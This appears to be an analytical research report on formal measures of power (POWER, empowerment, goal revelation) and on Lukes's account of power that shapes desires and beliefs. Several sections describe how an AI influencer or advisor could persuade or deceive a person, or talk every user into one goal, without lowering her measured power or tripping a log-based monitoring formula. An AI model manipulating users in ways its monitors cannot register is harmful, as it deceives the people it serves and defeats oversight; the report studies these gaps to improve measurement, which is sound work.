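# Power over Preferences and Beliefs, and Why Formal Measures of Power Miss It

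## What formal measures of power compute

A formal measure of power is a formula that gives a number for how much control an agent, such as a person, an organisation or an AI system, has over what happens. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons why AI researchers want such numbers: to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and to track how much power people keep as such systems spread. But people can lose power in more than one way. Suppose a student could go into medicine or law. Her father can steer her into medicine by refusing to pay for law school or by bringing her up to despise lawyers. The refusal removes an option, while the upbringing leaves the option open but removes her wish for it. The social theorist Steven Lukes thought earlier accounts had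 overlooked this second kind of power. Would a measure of power give the student a lower number in both cases?

Two measures recur in this research, POWER and empowerment. POWER is written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. Empowerment is a technical term here, unrelated to self-confidence.

### States, actions and rewards

POWER is defined on a Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual model for reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). An MDP has a set of *states*, the situations the world can be in, and a set of *actions*. For every state and action, a *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

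A *reward function*, R, represents a goal by giving every state a number, which is higher the more the goal favours being in that state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Rewards arrive over many steps, and a *discount rate*, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81.

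The value of a policy in a given state is the sum of discounted rewards it earns on average from that state. The *optimal value*, written V\*, is the value of the best policy. It measures only how well an agent in that state could do by a given goal if it chose perfectly.

### POWER

Philosophers disagree about what power is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adopts one prominent answer, the dispositional view, which it takes from the philosopher Faridun Sattarov. On this view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many different goals. Someone in physical restraints has little power because the restraints make most goals harder to pursue.

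Optimal value already captures the ability to achieve one goal. For a range of goals, Turner and colleagues take an average. They pick a probability distribution over reward functions, work out the optimal value for each, and average the results. Two corrections then give POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

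Here s is the state whose power is in question, 𝒟 is the distribution of reward functions, and 𝔼 is the average over reward functions drawn from 𝒟. For each reward function, the brackets contain the optimal value minus R(s), the reward of the agent's current state. The measure subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, so a high reward there should not count as power.

As γ approaches 1, future rewards count for more, and optimal value tends to grow without limit. The fraction in front corrects for this by dividing by the total weight on all future steps. With γ at 0.9, for example, those weights (0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on) add up to 9, and the fraction is 1/9. The result is an average reward per future step, on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

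Turner and colleagues work through a small example in which each state's reward is drawn independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The states can be pictured as rooms. In a locked room, the agent stays forever, whatever it does, and collects that room's reward at each step. The reward is a single draw, which averages 1/2, so the locked room's POWER is 1/2.

In a room with an open door to a second room, the agent can settle in either. The best policy under any goal is to settle in the room with the higher reward, so the POWER of the first room is the average of the larger of two draws. The larger draw falls below a number x only if both draws do, which has probability x², so its average is 2/3. The agent gains from the open door because it can choose the room that better suits its goal, whatever that goal is.

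There is an intermediate case in the same example. Imagine a room with a balcony on which nobody can remain: an agent that steps out has to come back in at the next step. If the balcony has the higher reward, the agent can enjoy it only every other step. Its POWER works out at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which always lies between 1/2 and 2/3. With γ at 0.9 the three cases look like this:

| Starting state | What the agent can do | Average optimal value | POWER |
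|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room | stay | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Room with a balcony | stay, or visit the balcony every other step | 5.8 | 0.59 |
| Room with an open door | settle in either of two rooms | 6.5 | 0.67 |

If the agent could also settle in a third room one step away, the figure would rise to 3/4, and a fourth such room would raise it to 4/5. Turner and colleagues also prove that no state can have more POWER than the average of the highest reward anywhere in the world. An agent reaches this limit if it can get to any state in one step with certainty and stay there.

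Taking options away from an agent shows up directly in these figures. Lock the open door, and 2/3 drops to 1/2.

### The goal distribution

The distribution 𝒟 is a *goal distribution*, a fixed set of possible goals with a weight on each. Some writers call it a prior over rewards, as in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which summarizes POWER as "the expected optimal value under a prior over rewards".

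One reason to average over goals that an agent may not have is that whoever is measuring its power may not know its goal. Turner and colleagues mention developers who deploy a system in a familiar environment without knowing the exact form of its reward, and people reasoning about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. A second reason appears in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which describes a method that penalises an AI agent for changing its own ability to complete a range of side tasks. The agent behaved conservatively even when the side tasks were random. The hope is that an agent which stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the right one, once its designers have worked out what that is.

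The uniform draws in the room example assume the least about which states are good. Other distributions give other scores, and Turner and colleagues write that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution." If all the weight is on a single goal that rewards only the locked room, the locked room has the highest POWER possible.

They handle this by comparing a distribution with its own rearrangements, in which the same rewards fall on different states. Suppose the world has three rooms, the locked one and the connected pair, and the goal rewards only one room. Of the three possible placements of the reward, one favours the locked room and two favour an agent in the connected pair, who can reach either of those rooms and stay. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one state offers a copy of all the worthwhile options at another, the first has at least as much POWER as the second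 under at least half of the rearrangements of any bounded distribution. With the uniform draws, rearranging changes nothing, so the ranking holds without qualification.

Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that most later theorems about power-seeking AI build on this model. Other measures also average or sum success over a fixed range of goals, and we can call the whole family *goal-averaged measures*. It includes the metric of human power that Heitzig and Potham propose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which aggregates a person's ability to attain each of many possible goals.

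### Empowerment

Empowerment came out of research on how animals and robots adapt. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank, and a person with more money. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued that all of these goods bring more options and more potential for control, and they looked for one quantity that would cover them all. They had a precedent in the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

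Counting an agent's actions would not measure its influence, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory, the mathematics of sending signals. In that theory, a channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, possibly with errors. They treated the agent's action as the signal sent, and what the agent's sensors pick up afterwards as the signal received. The more an observer could learn from the outcome about which action the agent took, the more influence the agent had.

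The formula needs two ingredients. *Entropy*, H, is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. *Mutual information*, I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With A for the action and S′ for the later state:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S') = \max_{p(a)} \left( H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \right)$$

The maximum runs over p(a), all the ways the agent could spread its choices over its actions, and information theorists call the result the *channel capacity*. It concerns what the agent could do, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject, that the agent need never do any of it.

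When every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent facing three doors that reliably lead to three different rooms has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Adding a fourth door into one of the same rooms doesn't change this figure. If there are only the original three doors and somebody locks one, the figure drops to 1 bit.

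Unreliable doors also lower the capacity. If each of two doors leads to its expected room nine times out of ten and to the other room otherwise, the capacity is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the room is random regardless of the door, the capacity is zero.

The same calculation works for sequences of actions. Salge and colleagues use a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but on open ground they lead to only 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a long straight corridor, the agent can reach only six squares, which gives 2.6 bits.

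Definitions of empowerment differ in what they put at the receiving end of the channel. Klyubin and colleagues insisted on the agent's own sensors. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the effect, it does not count towards the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it. Later work often uses the state of the world instead. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, the receiving end is a future state, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of it matter.

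None of these versions contains a reward function. Salge and colleagues consider this one of the measure's advantages. They call it task-independent because it depends on the agent's body and world but not on any particular purpose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe goals as "completely absent" from it.

### Actual goals and possible goals

An agent's *actual goal* is the one it has now. The goals in a goal distribution are *possible goals*, and the agent need not hold any of them. In the formula for POWER, R ranges over the possible goals, and each is evaluated as if the agent pursued it perfectly. The formula has no symbol for the agent's actual goal.

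Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same distinction in a table of the quantities they study. They list the goal variable as "none" for empowerment. For a measure built on goal attainment, like that of Heitzig and Potham, they list it as "counterfactual", because the measure is how likely a person would be to reach the goal if she were pursuing it. They add their own quantity, goal revelation, for which the goal is "latent". Here the person is actually pursuing one goal, unknown to an observer, and goal revelation is the number of bits the observer learns about that goal by watching what happens.

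We also need to distinguish *goal*, *preference*, *desire* and *belief*, because people confuse them in ordinary speech. A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about. In an MDP it is the reward function, and in some other models it is a set of states to reach. A preference is a comparison, such as the student's preference for medicine over law. Any reward function implies preferences, because it ranks the possible courses of events by their total reward, but a person can also have preferences about things she is not trying to bring about. A desire is a felt want. People have many desires, some of which conflict, and act on only a few. An MDP does not represent desires separately.

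A belief is what an agent takes to be true, including what it expects its actions to lead to. The basic definition of POWER does not account for mistaken beliefs, because it uses the policy that is best given how the world really works. Turner and colleagues offer a variant for agents with limited knowledge, which replaces the best policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about.

Their illustration has five possible end states, two of which the agent can reach only by choosing one exact action from an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and no change to the world, the agent scores 1/2 when it knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 with full knowledge.

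Salge and colleagues make a similar distinction for empowerment. An agent that calculates its empowerment from an inaccurate model of the world will get an inaccurate value, but its actual empowerment depends on its body and the world it is in.

The student's father can thus act on different parts of the model. If he refuses to pay for law school, he changes the transitions, since applying no longer leads to a place. If he falsely tells her that the school has closed, he changes her beliefs about the transitions. If he teaches her to despise lawyers, he changes her goal.

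## Why averaging over goals hides influence over another agent's goals

The student's POWER goes down when her father refuses to pay for law school, but it doesn't change when he raises her to despise lawyers, however well he succeeds. The following argument explains why. In it, the *influencer*, A, is the party that changes someone's goals or beliefs, and the *target*, B, is the party whose goals or beliefs change.

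1. B's score depends only on the outcomes B can reach and on the goal distribution.
2. The goal distribution stays the same whatever anyone does.
3. A can change B's actual goal without changing the outcomes B can reach.

So A can change B's actual goal and leave B's score exactly where it was.

For POWER, the claim about B's score follows from the formula. Turner and colleagues rewrite optimal value in terms of *visit distributions*, which record how much discounted time an agent spends in each state under a given policy. The set of visit distributions available from a state describes everything the agent can bring about from there. To score B, one finds the highest value that any distribution in this set earns under each possible goal, then averages those values over the goal distribution. The score therefore depends only on the set of available visit distributions, the goal distribution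 and the discount rate.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adopts a similar condition as its "neutrality" axiom, which requires that a person's power depend only on how attainable the possible goals are as a collection, not on which ones are attainable. The axiom applies to blocked options as well as to persuasion. Under it, if the father refuses to pay for law school, the student loses the same amount of power whether she dreamed of being a lawyer or never wanted to be one.

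Whoever measures power chooses to hold the goal distribution fixed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say explicitly that the prior they use in goal revelation is fixed before the interaction starts and does not depend on what the robot does. Their model divides the interaction into windows and draws a new goal for the person at the start of each one. The robot can't persuade the person to adopt a different goal, because the goal stays the same within a window and the next one is drawn from the same distribution whatever the robot said.

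A can change B's goal without changing her options, as upbringing, advertising and argument sometimes do. Her options may shrink later as a result. A student who despises lawyers will not sit the law school entrance exam, and her POWER drops once the deadline has passed. But it would drop by the same amount if she had wanted to be a lawyer and missed the exam because she overslept, so the drop doesn't show that anyone influenced her goal.

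### Three doors

The following example is not in any of these papers; its figures were calculated for this report using Turner and colleagues' formula. B stands in a corridor with three doors. Each door leads to a different room and locks behind her, so she stays in whichever room she enters. The rooms' rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, as before.

Under any goal, B's best policy is to enter the room with the highest reward. Her POWER is therefore the average of the largest of three draws, which is 3/4. The discount rate makes no difference, because she collects the same reward at every step after the first.

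If A locks one of the doors, B can still choose the better of the two remaining rooms, and her POWER falls to 2/3. If A pushes her through a door he picked without regard to her goals, the value of her room is a single draw, and her POWER falls to 1/2.

Now suppose A leaves the doors alone and talks to B until she wants the third room most. She walks in, as he intended. Her POWER in the corridor is 3/4 both before and after the conversation, because all three doors are still open and the average is taken over the same goals.

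B may end up in the same room whether A pushed her or persuaded her. In both cases, that room is worth 1/2 on average by the goal she started with. POWER does not capture this value because it measures what B could achieve, not what she does achieve.

A defender of the measure can say that this result is correct, because on the dispositional view power is an ability, and B kept hers. If she had wanted to go to another room, even after she was in the corridor, she could have done so without anyone's permission. A person whom A is pushing doesn't have that freedom. I think this defence is right about what the number means. But being able to choose another room is of little use to B when A controlled whether she wanted to, and her score doesn't reflect that control.

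### The influencer's score

A's own score does partly reflect his influence over B. Suppose A's possible goals concern which room B ends up in, and his reward for each room is again drawn uniformly, independently of B's rewards. If A has no influence over B, she goes where she likes, so his reward is a single random draw and his POWER is 1/2. If he can decide which door she takes, he can choose the best of three draws, and his POWER is 3/4.

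The calculation is the same whether A pushes B, pays her (ignoring what the payment costs him) or persuades her, because A's score, like B's, depends only on the outcomes he can reach. If persuasion works with probability p, his score is 1/2 + p/4, so a 60% chance of success gives him 0.65. He would also score 0.65 if he used force with the same chance of success. The transition function gives the probability that A's action leads to B being in the third room, and it treats B's will as part of the process that connects the two.

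POWER therefore includes the control over the outcome that A gains by persuading B, but it doesn't show that this control comes from changing what B wants.

The two scores also rest on incompatible assumptions. If A uses force, he gains a quarter and B loses a quarter, but if he uses persuasion, he gains a quarter and B loses nothing. Both then have 3/4, the score for being able to choose among three rooms, although B will enter only one room. B's score is calculated as if she will pursue each possible goal to the end, while A's is calculated as if she will pursue whatever goal he gives her. Each score makes sense by itself, but together they do not describe how A and B divide control.

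This bears on when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, a question Turner and colleagues leave open. In the corridor, A can gain all the POWER there is to gain over B's destination without lowering B's POWER at all. A researcher who looked only for falling POWER would not find disempowerment here.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* instead scores the influencer, an AI advisor, by how far it could move events from the course they would take if the person acted without it. This score doesn't require specifying goals for the advisor, and it counts the capacity to derail the person's plans the same as the capacity to help with them. It still measures only the size of the advisor's effect, not how the effect comes about.

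### Putting B's goal into the state

The natural fix is to treat B's goal as part of the world. A state can include anything, so it can record both B's location and her current goal, and what A says to B can then change that goal.

B's POWER is still 3/4. The formula finds the best policy for each possible reward function, and that policy still maximizes the same reward function in states where, according to the new entry, B wants something else. The entry therefore has no effect on what she does.

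We could also let B have preferences about her own goals, so that the reward depends on both the room she is in and what she wants when she is there. Suppose her goal can take two forms and she can choose between them. She then has six combinations of room and goal, and her POWER is 6/7, the average of the largest of six draws. If A takes over the choice of goal, she is left with three combinations and her POWER falls to 3/4. But it would fall by the same amount if each room had a lamp with two settings and A took control of the lamp. The calculation counts B's goal as one more thing she might like to control, and leaves out its role in steering everything else she does.

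If the transition function makes B do whatever her current goal dictates, she has no choices for the formula to optimise. Only one room can result, so her POWER is 1/2 even if A never comes near her. B's goal therefore either has no effect on the score or determines all her actions and leaves her without options.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related limit of DR-MDPs, decision models in which a person's reward function can change. The paper notes that adding the person's changing cognitive state to the state of the world would not settle which of her reward functions should be used to judge the outcome.

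There is one way of modelling persuasion that does lower B's score, which is to treat it as interference with her actions. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, some fraction of a person's behaviour follows the advisor's messages, whatever she had planned herself. Her power is the value she can guarantee for each possible goal against the worst messages the advisor could send. Put B in the corridor with that fraction at 0.6. Four times in ten she enters her chosen room, and six times in ten a hostile advisor sends her to the worst one. The best of three draws averages 3/4 and the worst averages 1/4, so her guarantee averages 0.45. (The averaging is an addition; the paper deliberately avoids any weighting of goals.)

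But this B still wants what she wanted before. The paper gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions and, a year later, can't reconstruct the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant. The paper calls this condition "goals intact and hands tied". It contrasts this with "hands free and aim moved", B's condition after A has talked to her, and leaves that second condition for future work.

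### Letting the goal distribution follow B

Suppose instead that we replace the fixed goal distribution with one that puts all the weight on B's actual goal, and we move the weight whenever A changes that goal. The score now responds to persuasion, but it can rise even when B loses options. Say B's goal gives the three rooms rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so her POWER is 0.9. A locks the first two doors and persuades her to value the third room at 1. Her POWER is now 1, higher than when every door was open. The same problem arises in the debate over whether measures of freedom should weight options by what people actually want.

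A less drastic idea is to take the goal distribution from data. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow for this where records of past interactions exist, and propose a formula for monitoring the users of a deployed system from its logs. The formula gives a lower bound on goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns about a user's goal from what happens. It uses two averages: how often users attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the possible goals an interaction satisfies, whether or not the user was pursuing them.

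Suppose four goals are equally common among users, and every user attains the goal she pursues and no other. The formula gives 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. Now suppose the system talks every user into the same goal, and they all attain it. Neither average has changed, so the formula still gives 2 bits. The true figure is zero, because an observer who already knows the shared goal learns nothing more about a user's goal by watching her attain it.

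The theorem behind the formula is correct, but it assumes that the four goals are equally common, and the persuasion has made that false. Counting how often each goal appears in the logs could reveal the change, but the monitoring formula does not include this check.

### False beliefs

Deception is a separate problem, which arises because POWER is defined using optimal policies. Suppose A falsely tells B that the third door is locked. B's POWER remains 3/4, because the best policy for any goal that favours the third room is still to go through the third door. The formula uses that policy whether or not B would ever try the handle.

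Turner and colleagues recognise the general problem. They point out that some policy has the reader choosing the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. Their variant for agents with limited knowledge uses a function called *pol*, which gives the best policy the agent knows about for each possible goal. If a lie makes B believe that the third door is locked, *pol* selects the policy of going to the better of the other two rooms, and her score is 2/3, the same as if the door were really locked.

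A lie can lower B's score more than force does. Suppose A swaps the signs on the doors so that every sign is wrong. B heads for the best room and always ends up in one of the other two. The values of the three rooms add up to 3/2 on average, and the best room accounts for 3/4, which leaves an average of 3/8 for each of the others. Her score is therefore 3/8, compared with 1/2 when A pushes her through a random door, because a random push still takes her to her favourite room one time in three.

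Relaxing optimality in this way does not make the measure sensitive to changes in B's goal. The function pol takes each possible goal as input, and it does not depend on which goal B actually has. After A persuades B to want the third room, she still knows how to reach the other two, so her score under this variant is also 3/4.

Other measures that model a fallible person can also register some deception. In Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the robot predicts a person's behaviour from her own assessment of the situation, including her beliefs about how other people will act. The robot then estimates that behaviour's chance of success from its own view of what they will do. If a lie about other people leads her into a plan that fails, her score should go down.

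Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also calculate a person's ability from a model in which she need not act optimally. However, they assume that the person, the robot and the observer all see the true state of the world. A therefore could not convince B that an open door is shut, though he might still mislead her about where it goes. A lie can lower B's score only if the model of B includes the mistake it causes. If A also does the scoring and his model overestimates B, her calculated power will be too high.

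The line between a belief and a goal also depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. Suppose the father tells his daughter that lawyers are miserable. In a model whose final states are just "doctor" and "lawyer", the remark can only influence her by making her value the state "lawyer" less. That is a change of goal, so her score stays the same. In a model that separates miserable lawyers from contented ones, the same remark changes her beliefs about where law school leads. If the remark is false, a measure that allows for a fallible agent can then give her a lower score.

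### The same cases under empowerment

Empowerment involves no goals, so a change in B's goal has nothing in the formula to act on. Beliefs drop out as well, because the maximum in the formula does not depend on how B would actually behave. The corridor compares as follows:

| What A does | B's POWER | B's POWER, given what she knows | B's empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
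| Locks one door | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Pushes B through a door | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Talks B into wanting one room | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Says falsely that one door is locked | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Swaps the signs on the doors | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.58 |

A's empowerment over B's destination goes from zero to 1.58 bits once he can decide which door she takes, again by whatever means.

Empowerment is a partial exception when it is measured at the agent's own sensors. If A makes the three rooms look identical to B, she can't tell the results of her actions apart, and her empowerment falls to zero. But if A swaps the rooms' appearances so that each looks like another, she can still distinguish three results, and her empowerment stays at 1.58 bits even though she is wrong about all three rooms.

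This is an example of the general fact that relabeling does not change mutual information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of it for goal revelation. In their smallest case, a person has two possible goals, and one interface gives her the goal she pursues nine times in ten. A second interface switches the two results, so she never gets the goal she pursues. An observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal with either interface.

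### How far the conclusion reaches

Influence over another agent's goals can stay hidden even without averaging. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* drops the weights on goals and compares positions directly. One position gives at least as much power as another if it makes available every future that the other does. The paper treats POWER and empowerment as two of the many ways to turn a set of available futures into a number. If A changes only B's goal, the set stays the same, and so does any number that depends only on the set. Keeping a separate figure for each possible goal, as the paper does, doesn't help either, because the list already includes every goal B might come to have and so doesn't change when B's goal does.

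The conclusion therefore covers goal-averaged measures, empowerment, and any other measure whose only inputs are B's available futures and a fixed range of goals. It also covers the variants with a fallible agent, as long as A changes B's goal without changing how well she would pursue the others. It does not cover some other possible measures, such as one that takes B's actual goal as an input or one that scores A by how much he changes what she wants.

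It also doesn't follow that B's score *should* fall. A teacher who gives a pupil a love of chemistry changes her goals but not her options, just as the father does when he teaches his daughter to despise lawyers. A measure that fell whenever one person changed another's goals would count both as a loss of power. To treat them differently, it would need a way to tell which changes reduce a person's power, and neither the person's available futures nor the goal distribution provides one.

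## Lukes's account of power that shapes desires and beliefs

Steven Lukes proposed a test that could distinguish the chemistry teacher from the father who turns his daughter against lawyers. The test is whether the influence goes against the target's *real interests*, which he took to be what she would want if she could choose free of the influencer's power. Lukes first made the argument in a short book, *Power: A Radical View* (1974). *Power* (Lukes 2005) reprints that book and adds a long defence of it, and Lukes wrote two more chapters for the third edition (2021).

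The book grew out of a debate about who runs American cities. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven and attributed power to whoever got their way when people openly disagreed. Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz held a two-dimensional view, in which a group also has power if it can keep an issue off the agenda.

On both views, power requires a conflict between what people want that a researcher can find. Bachrach and Baratz, unlike Dahl, also looked at grievances that never reached the council chamber, but where they found no grievance, they presumed that people agreed with how things were. Lukes objected that this presumption by definition rules out the most effective kind of power. A can make B do what she doesn't want to do, but he can also shape what she wants, and then she has no reason to resist.

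This is the *third dimension of power*, and it works through beliefs as well as desires. People may accept their place because they can imagine no other, think it natural and unchangeable, or value it as God's will. Lukes thought the mass media, ordinary upbringing and control of information were enough to produce this acceptance, without anything as drastic as brainwashing. He found examples in Dahl's own book, where Dahl wrote that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them.

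### What the argument needs

Under Lukes's 1974 definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Lukes treats all three views of power as interpretations of this definition that differ over what B's interests are. Dahl identifies people's interests with the policies they support when they take part in politics. Bachrach and Baratz add the complaints of people whom the political system shuts out. Lukes thinks people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against them, so he identifies their interests with what they would want if they were able to make the choice.

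If A can shape B's wants, and her wants can differ from her interests, then A can act against her interests while she gets everything she wants. An observer would see no open conflict, only what Lukes calls a latent conflict between A's interests and the ones B would recognise under better conditions.

Lukes's account depends on the premise about real interests. Suppose instead that B's interests are simply her present wants. Once the father has succeeded, his daughter wants to study medicine and does so, so nobody has acted against her interests and he has exercised no power. If we ignore interests and count every influence on wants as domination, then the chemistry teacher dominates just as the father does, and so does anyone who ever fed a child. Lukes takes the last example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that we generally come to like the food we grew up on. If that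 showed that our culture dominates us, the word "domination" would no longer distinguish one kind of influence from another.

Lukes wanted B herself, rather than A or a theorist, to identify her real interests, by choosing "under conditions of relative autonomy" and in particular independently of A's power. To say that the father exercised power over his daughter is therefore to claim that she would otherwise have wanted something else, and that he prevented this by some means. (What "otherwise" should mean is a separate problem.) The first claim is easy to support when two people openly disagree, because we know what the loser wanted, but without a disagreement a researcher has to find other evidence.

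### Evidence about conflicts that never happened

Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, doubted that such evidence could exist. He argued that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and a researcher has to choose which of them to explain. Dahl's methods had a good chance of detecting any outcome that people in the town wanted and pursued. A researcher who chose an outcome nobody there had sought was an outsider deciding what the townspeople ought to care about. Raymond Wolfinger argued that the absence of a demand is ambiguous. Suppose a theory predicts that people left to themselves will demand higher taxes on the rich, and they don't. A researcher can't tell from this alone whether somebody's power has stopped them or the theory is wrong.

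Lukes answered that the difficulty of showing power does not prove its absence, but he made a better case with a comparison by Matthew Crenson. Crenson had asked why some American cities acted on air pollution much later than others. He compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. US Steel had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation.

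US Steel barely had to do anything. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then take no position, which left the campaigners without an opponent. Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to get much political attention where industry had a reputation for power.

The second city partly answers Wolfinger's point, because it shows what similar people did where no single company was so dominant. It also helps that hardly anyone disputes that breathing poison is harmful. But Gary is a weak example of power shaping what people want, because its residents may have disliked the smoke all along and feared for their jobs. Lukes himself places Crenson's study on the border between the second and third dimensions of power.

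Lukes's verdict on the case assumed that the steelworkers could have clean air without losing work. Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that this assumption is what is in question. People who knowingly put up with bad air in exchange for wages have made a trade, and nobody need have changed what they want. Lukes had already considered such a trade in his 2005 chapters, using an idea from the political theorist Keith Dowding. On this view, the steelworkers' wider interest was in not having to make the trade, which would have required national pollution controls so that no town lost out. This is a reasonable account of their interests, but it locates the power in the options they faced rather than in any change to their desires.

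Better evidence for the third dimension might come from moments when control weakens. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci thought that a subordinate group could profess its rulers' worldview in normal times but occasionally act on a different one. Lukes suggests watching what people do in "abnormal times", such as when control loosened in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Even in normal times, a researcher can see whether people take opportunities to escape.

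Some people in the Indian caste system, for instance, seem not to have accepted its hierarchy, though from outside it can look as if everyone does. Low castes often raised their standing by adopting Brahmin customs, which the rules forbade, and Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality. Lukes admits that the adoption of Brahmin customs is ambiguous evidence, because people who climb a hierarchy may well believe in it.

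John Gaventa took up these ideas in a study of the Clear Fork Valley in central Appalachia. *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa 1982, first published in 1980) examines forces that shape people's actions and consciousness without showing up in formal politics. It follows the valley over time and covers, among other topics, the industry that turned it into a company valley, the union protests that rose and collapsed between 1929 and 1933, local elections, and a reform movement inside the miners' union.

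The same valley saw both long quiet and open revolt, so the two can be compared without finding a similar town elsewhere. If people protest when a company loses some of its power over them, their earlier silence is poor evidence that they were content. But this pattern is not by itself evidence that anyone had shaped their wants, because miners who had always wanted better pay and were afraid to ask for it would also keep quiet under a strong company and protest under a weak one. The same doubt applies to the Czechs in 1968.

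Gaventa's later work emphasizes resistance. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2019) objects to commentators who use cultural stereotypes to explain support for Donald Trump in the region, and argues that they overlook widespread rural resistance there, past and present.

### Hidden dissent

James Scott built a theory on the possibility that people stay quiet only out of caution. He studied slavery, serfdom, untouchability, colonial rule and prisons, and concluded that people in such conditions mostly act a part. They show deference in front of their masters, which Scott calls the public transcript. They say what they think among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings, which he calls the hidden transcript. Some of the hidden transcript is also expressed publicly in disguise, as rumours, jokes, songs and folktales. A historian who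 sees only the public transcript will mistake deference for consent.

Scott was arguing against *false consciousness*, which in Marxist writing means that people fail to recognise their own interests because they have absorbed a dominant group's ideas. He distinguished a thick version, in which people come to believe in the values that justify their subordination, from a thin one, in which they merely think the social order is natural and inevitable and resign themselves to it.

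He rejected both for the societies he studied. He argued that slaves and peasants did imagine a world with the ranks reversed or abolished, and that they acted on the idea when they could. Their uprisings were frequent and almost always failed, so if they misjudged their chances, they overestimated them.

If Scott is right about a village, the landlord has restricted what the peasants can do without changing what they want, and goal-averaged measures already capture that restriction.

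Lukes accepts much of Scott's evidence but doubts how widely it applies. Most of it comes from systems of open force, and Scott himself thinks force makes willing obedience less likely, because someone who obeys under threat needs no further reason to obey. His cases may therefore be the ones where power shapes desires least often. Scott also concedes that public behaviour alone can't show how much of it is prudence and how much is real submission, yet his method is to read it as prudence. Lukes sees no reason why a person couldn't keep up an act in front of a landlord while half believing in it.

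Scott grants that people may come to accept a low position if they expect to rise out of it, or if they live under total control, as in a thought-reform camp. He also remarks that Gaventa's study of the miners supports both the thick and the thin version, though he thinks his own account supplies something missing from it. Neither Scott nor Lukes has a general result about how often people's wants change. Lukes needs to show only that they sometimes do, but he then needs separate evidence for each case where he claims they did.

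### Who decides what B's interests are

Polsby also objected that an analyst who can assign real interests to a class of people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree. Lukes hoped to avoid this by letting B, the person subject to power, decide what B's real interests are.

Ted Benton replied that B can't make the choice that would reveal her real interests, because she lives under A's power. Someone else has to work out what she would choose in conditions that may never have existed, and that person also picks the conditions. It is unclear how much power A would have to withdraw before B's choices revealed her real interests, whether a third party, C, might be influencing her in the meantime, and why autonomy should be the condition that counts.

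Benton also doubted that the question always makes sense. If the daughter had been raised entirely differently, it is unclear whether the woman who then chose law would be the person whose interests we were asking about. Another early critic, Bradshaw, argued that the thought experiment would end up placing B in a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena".

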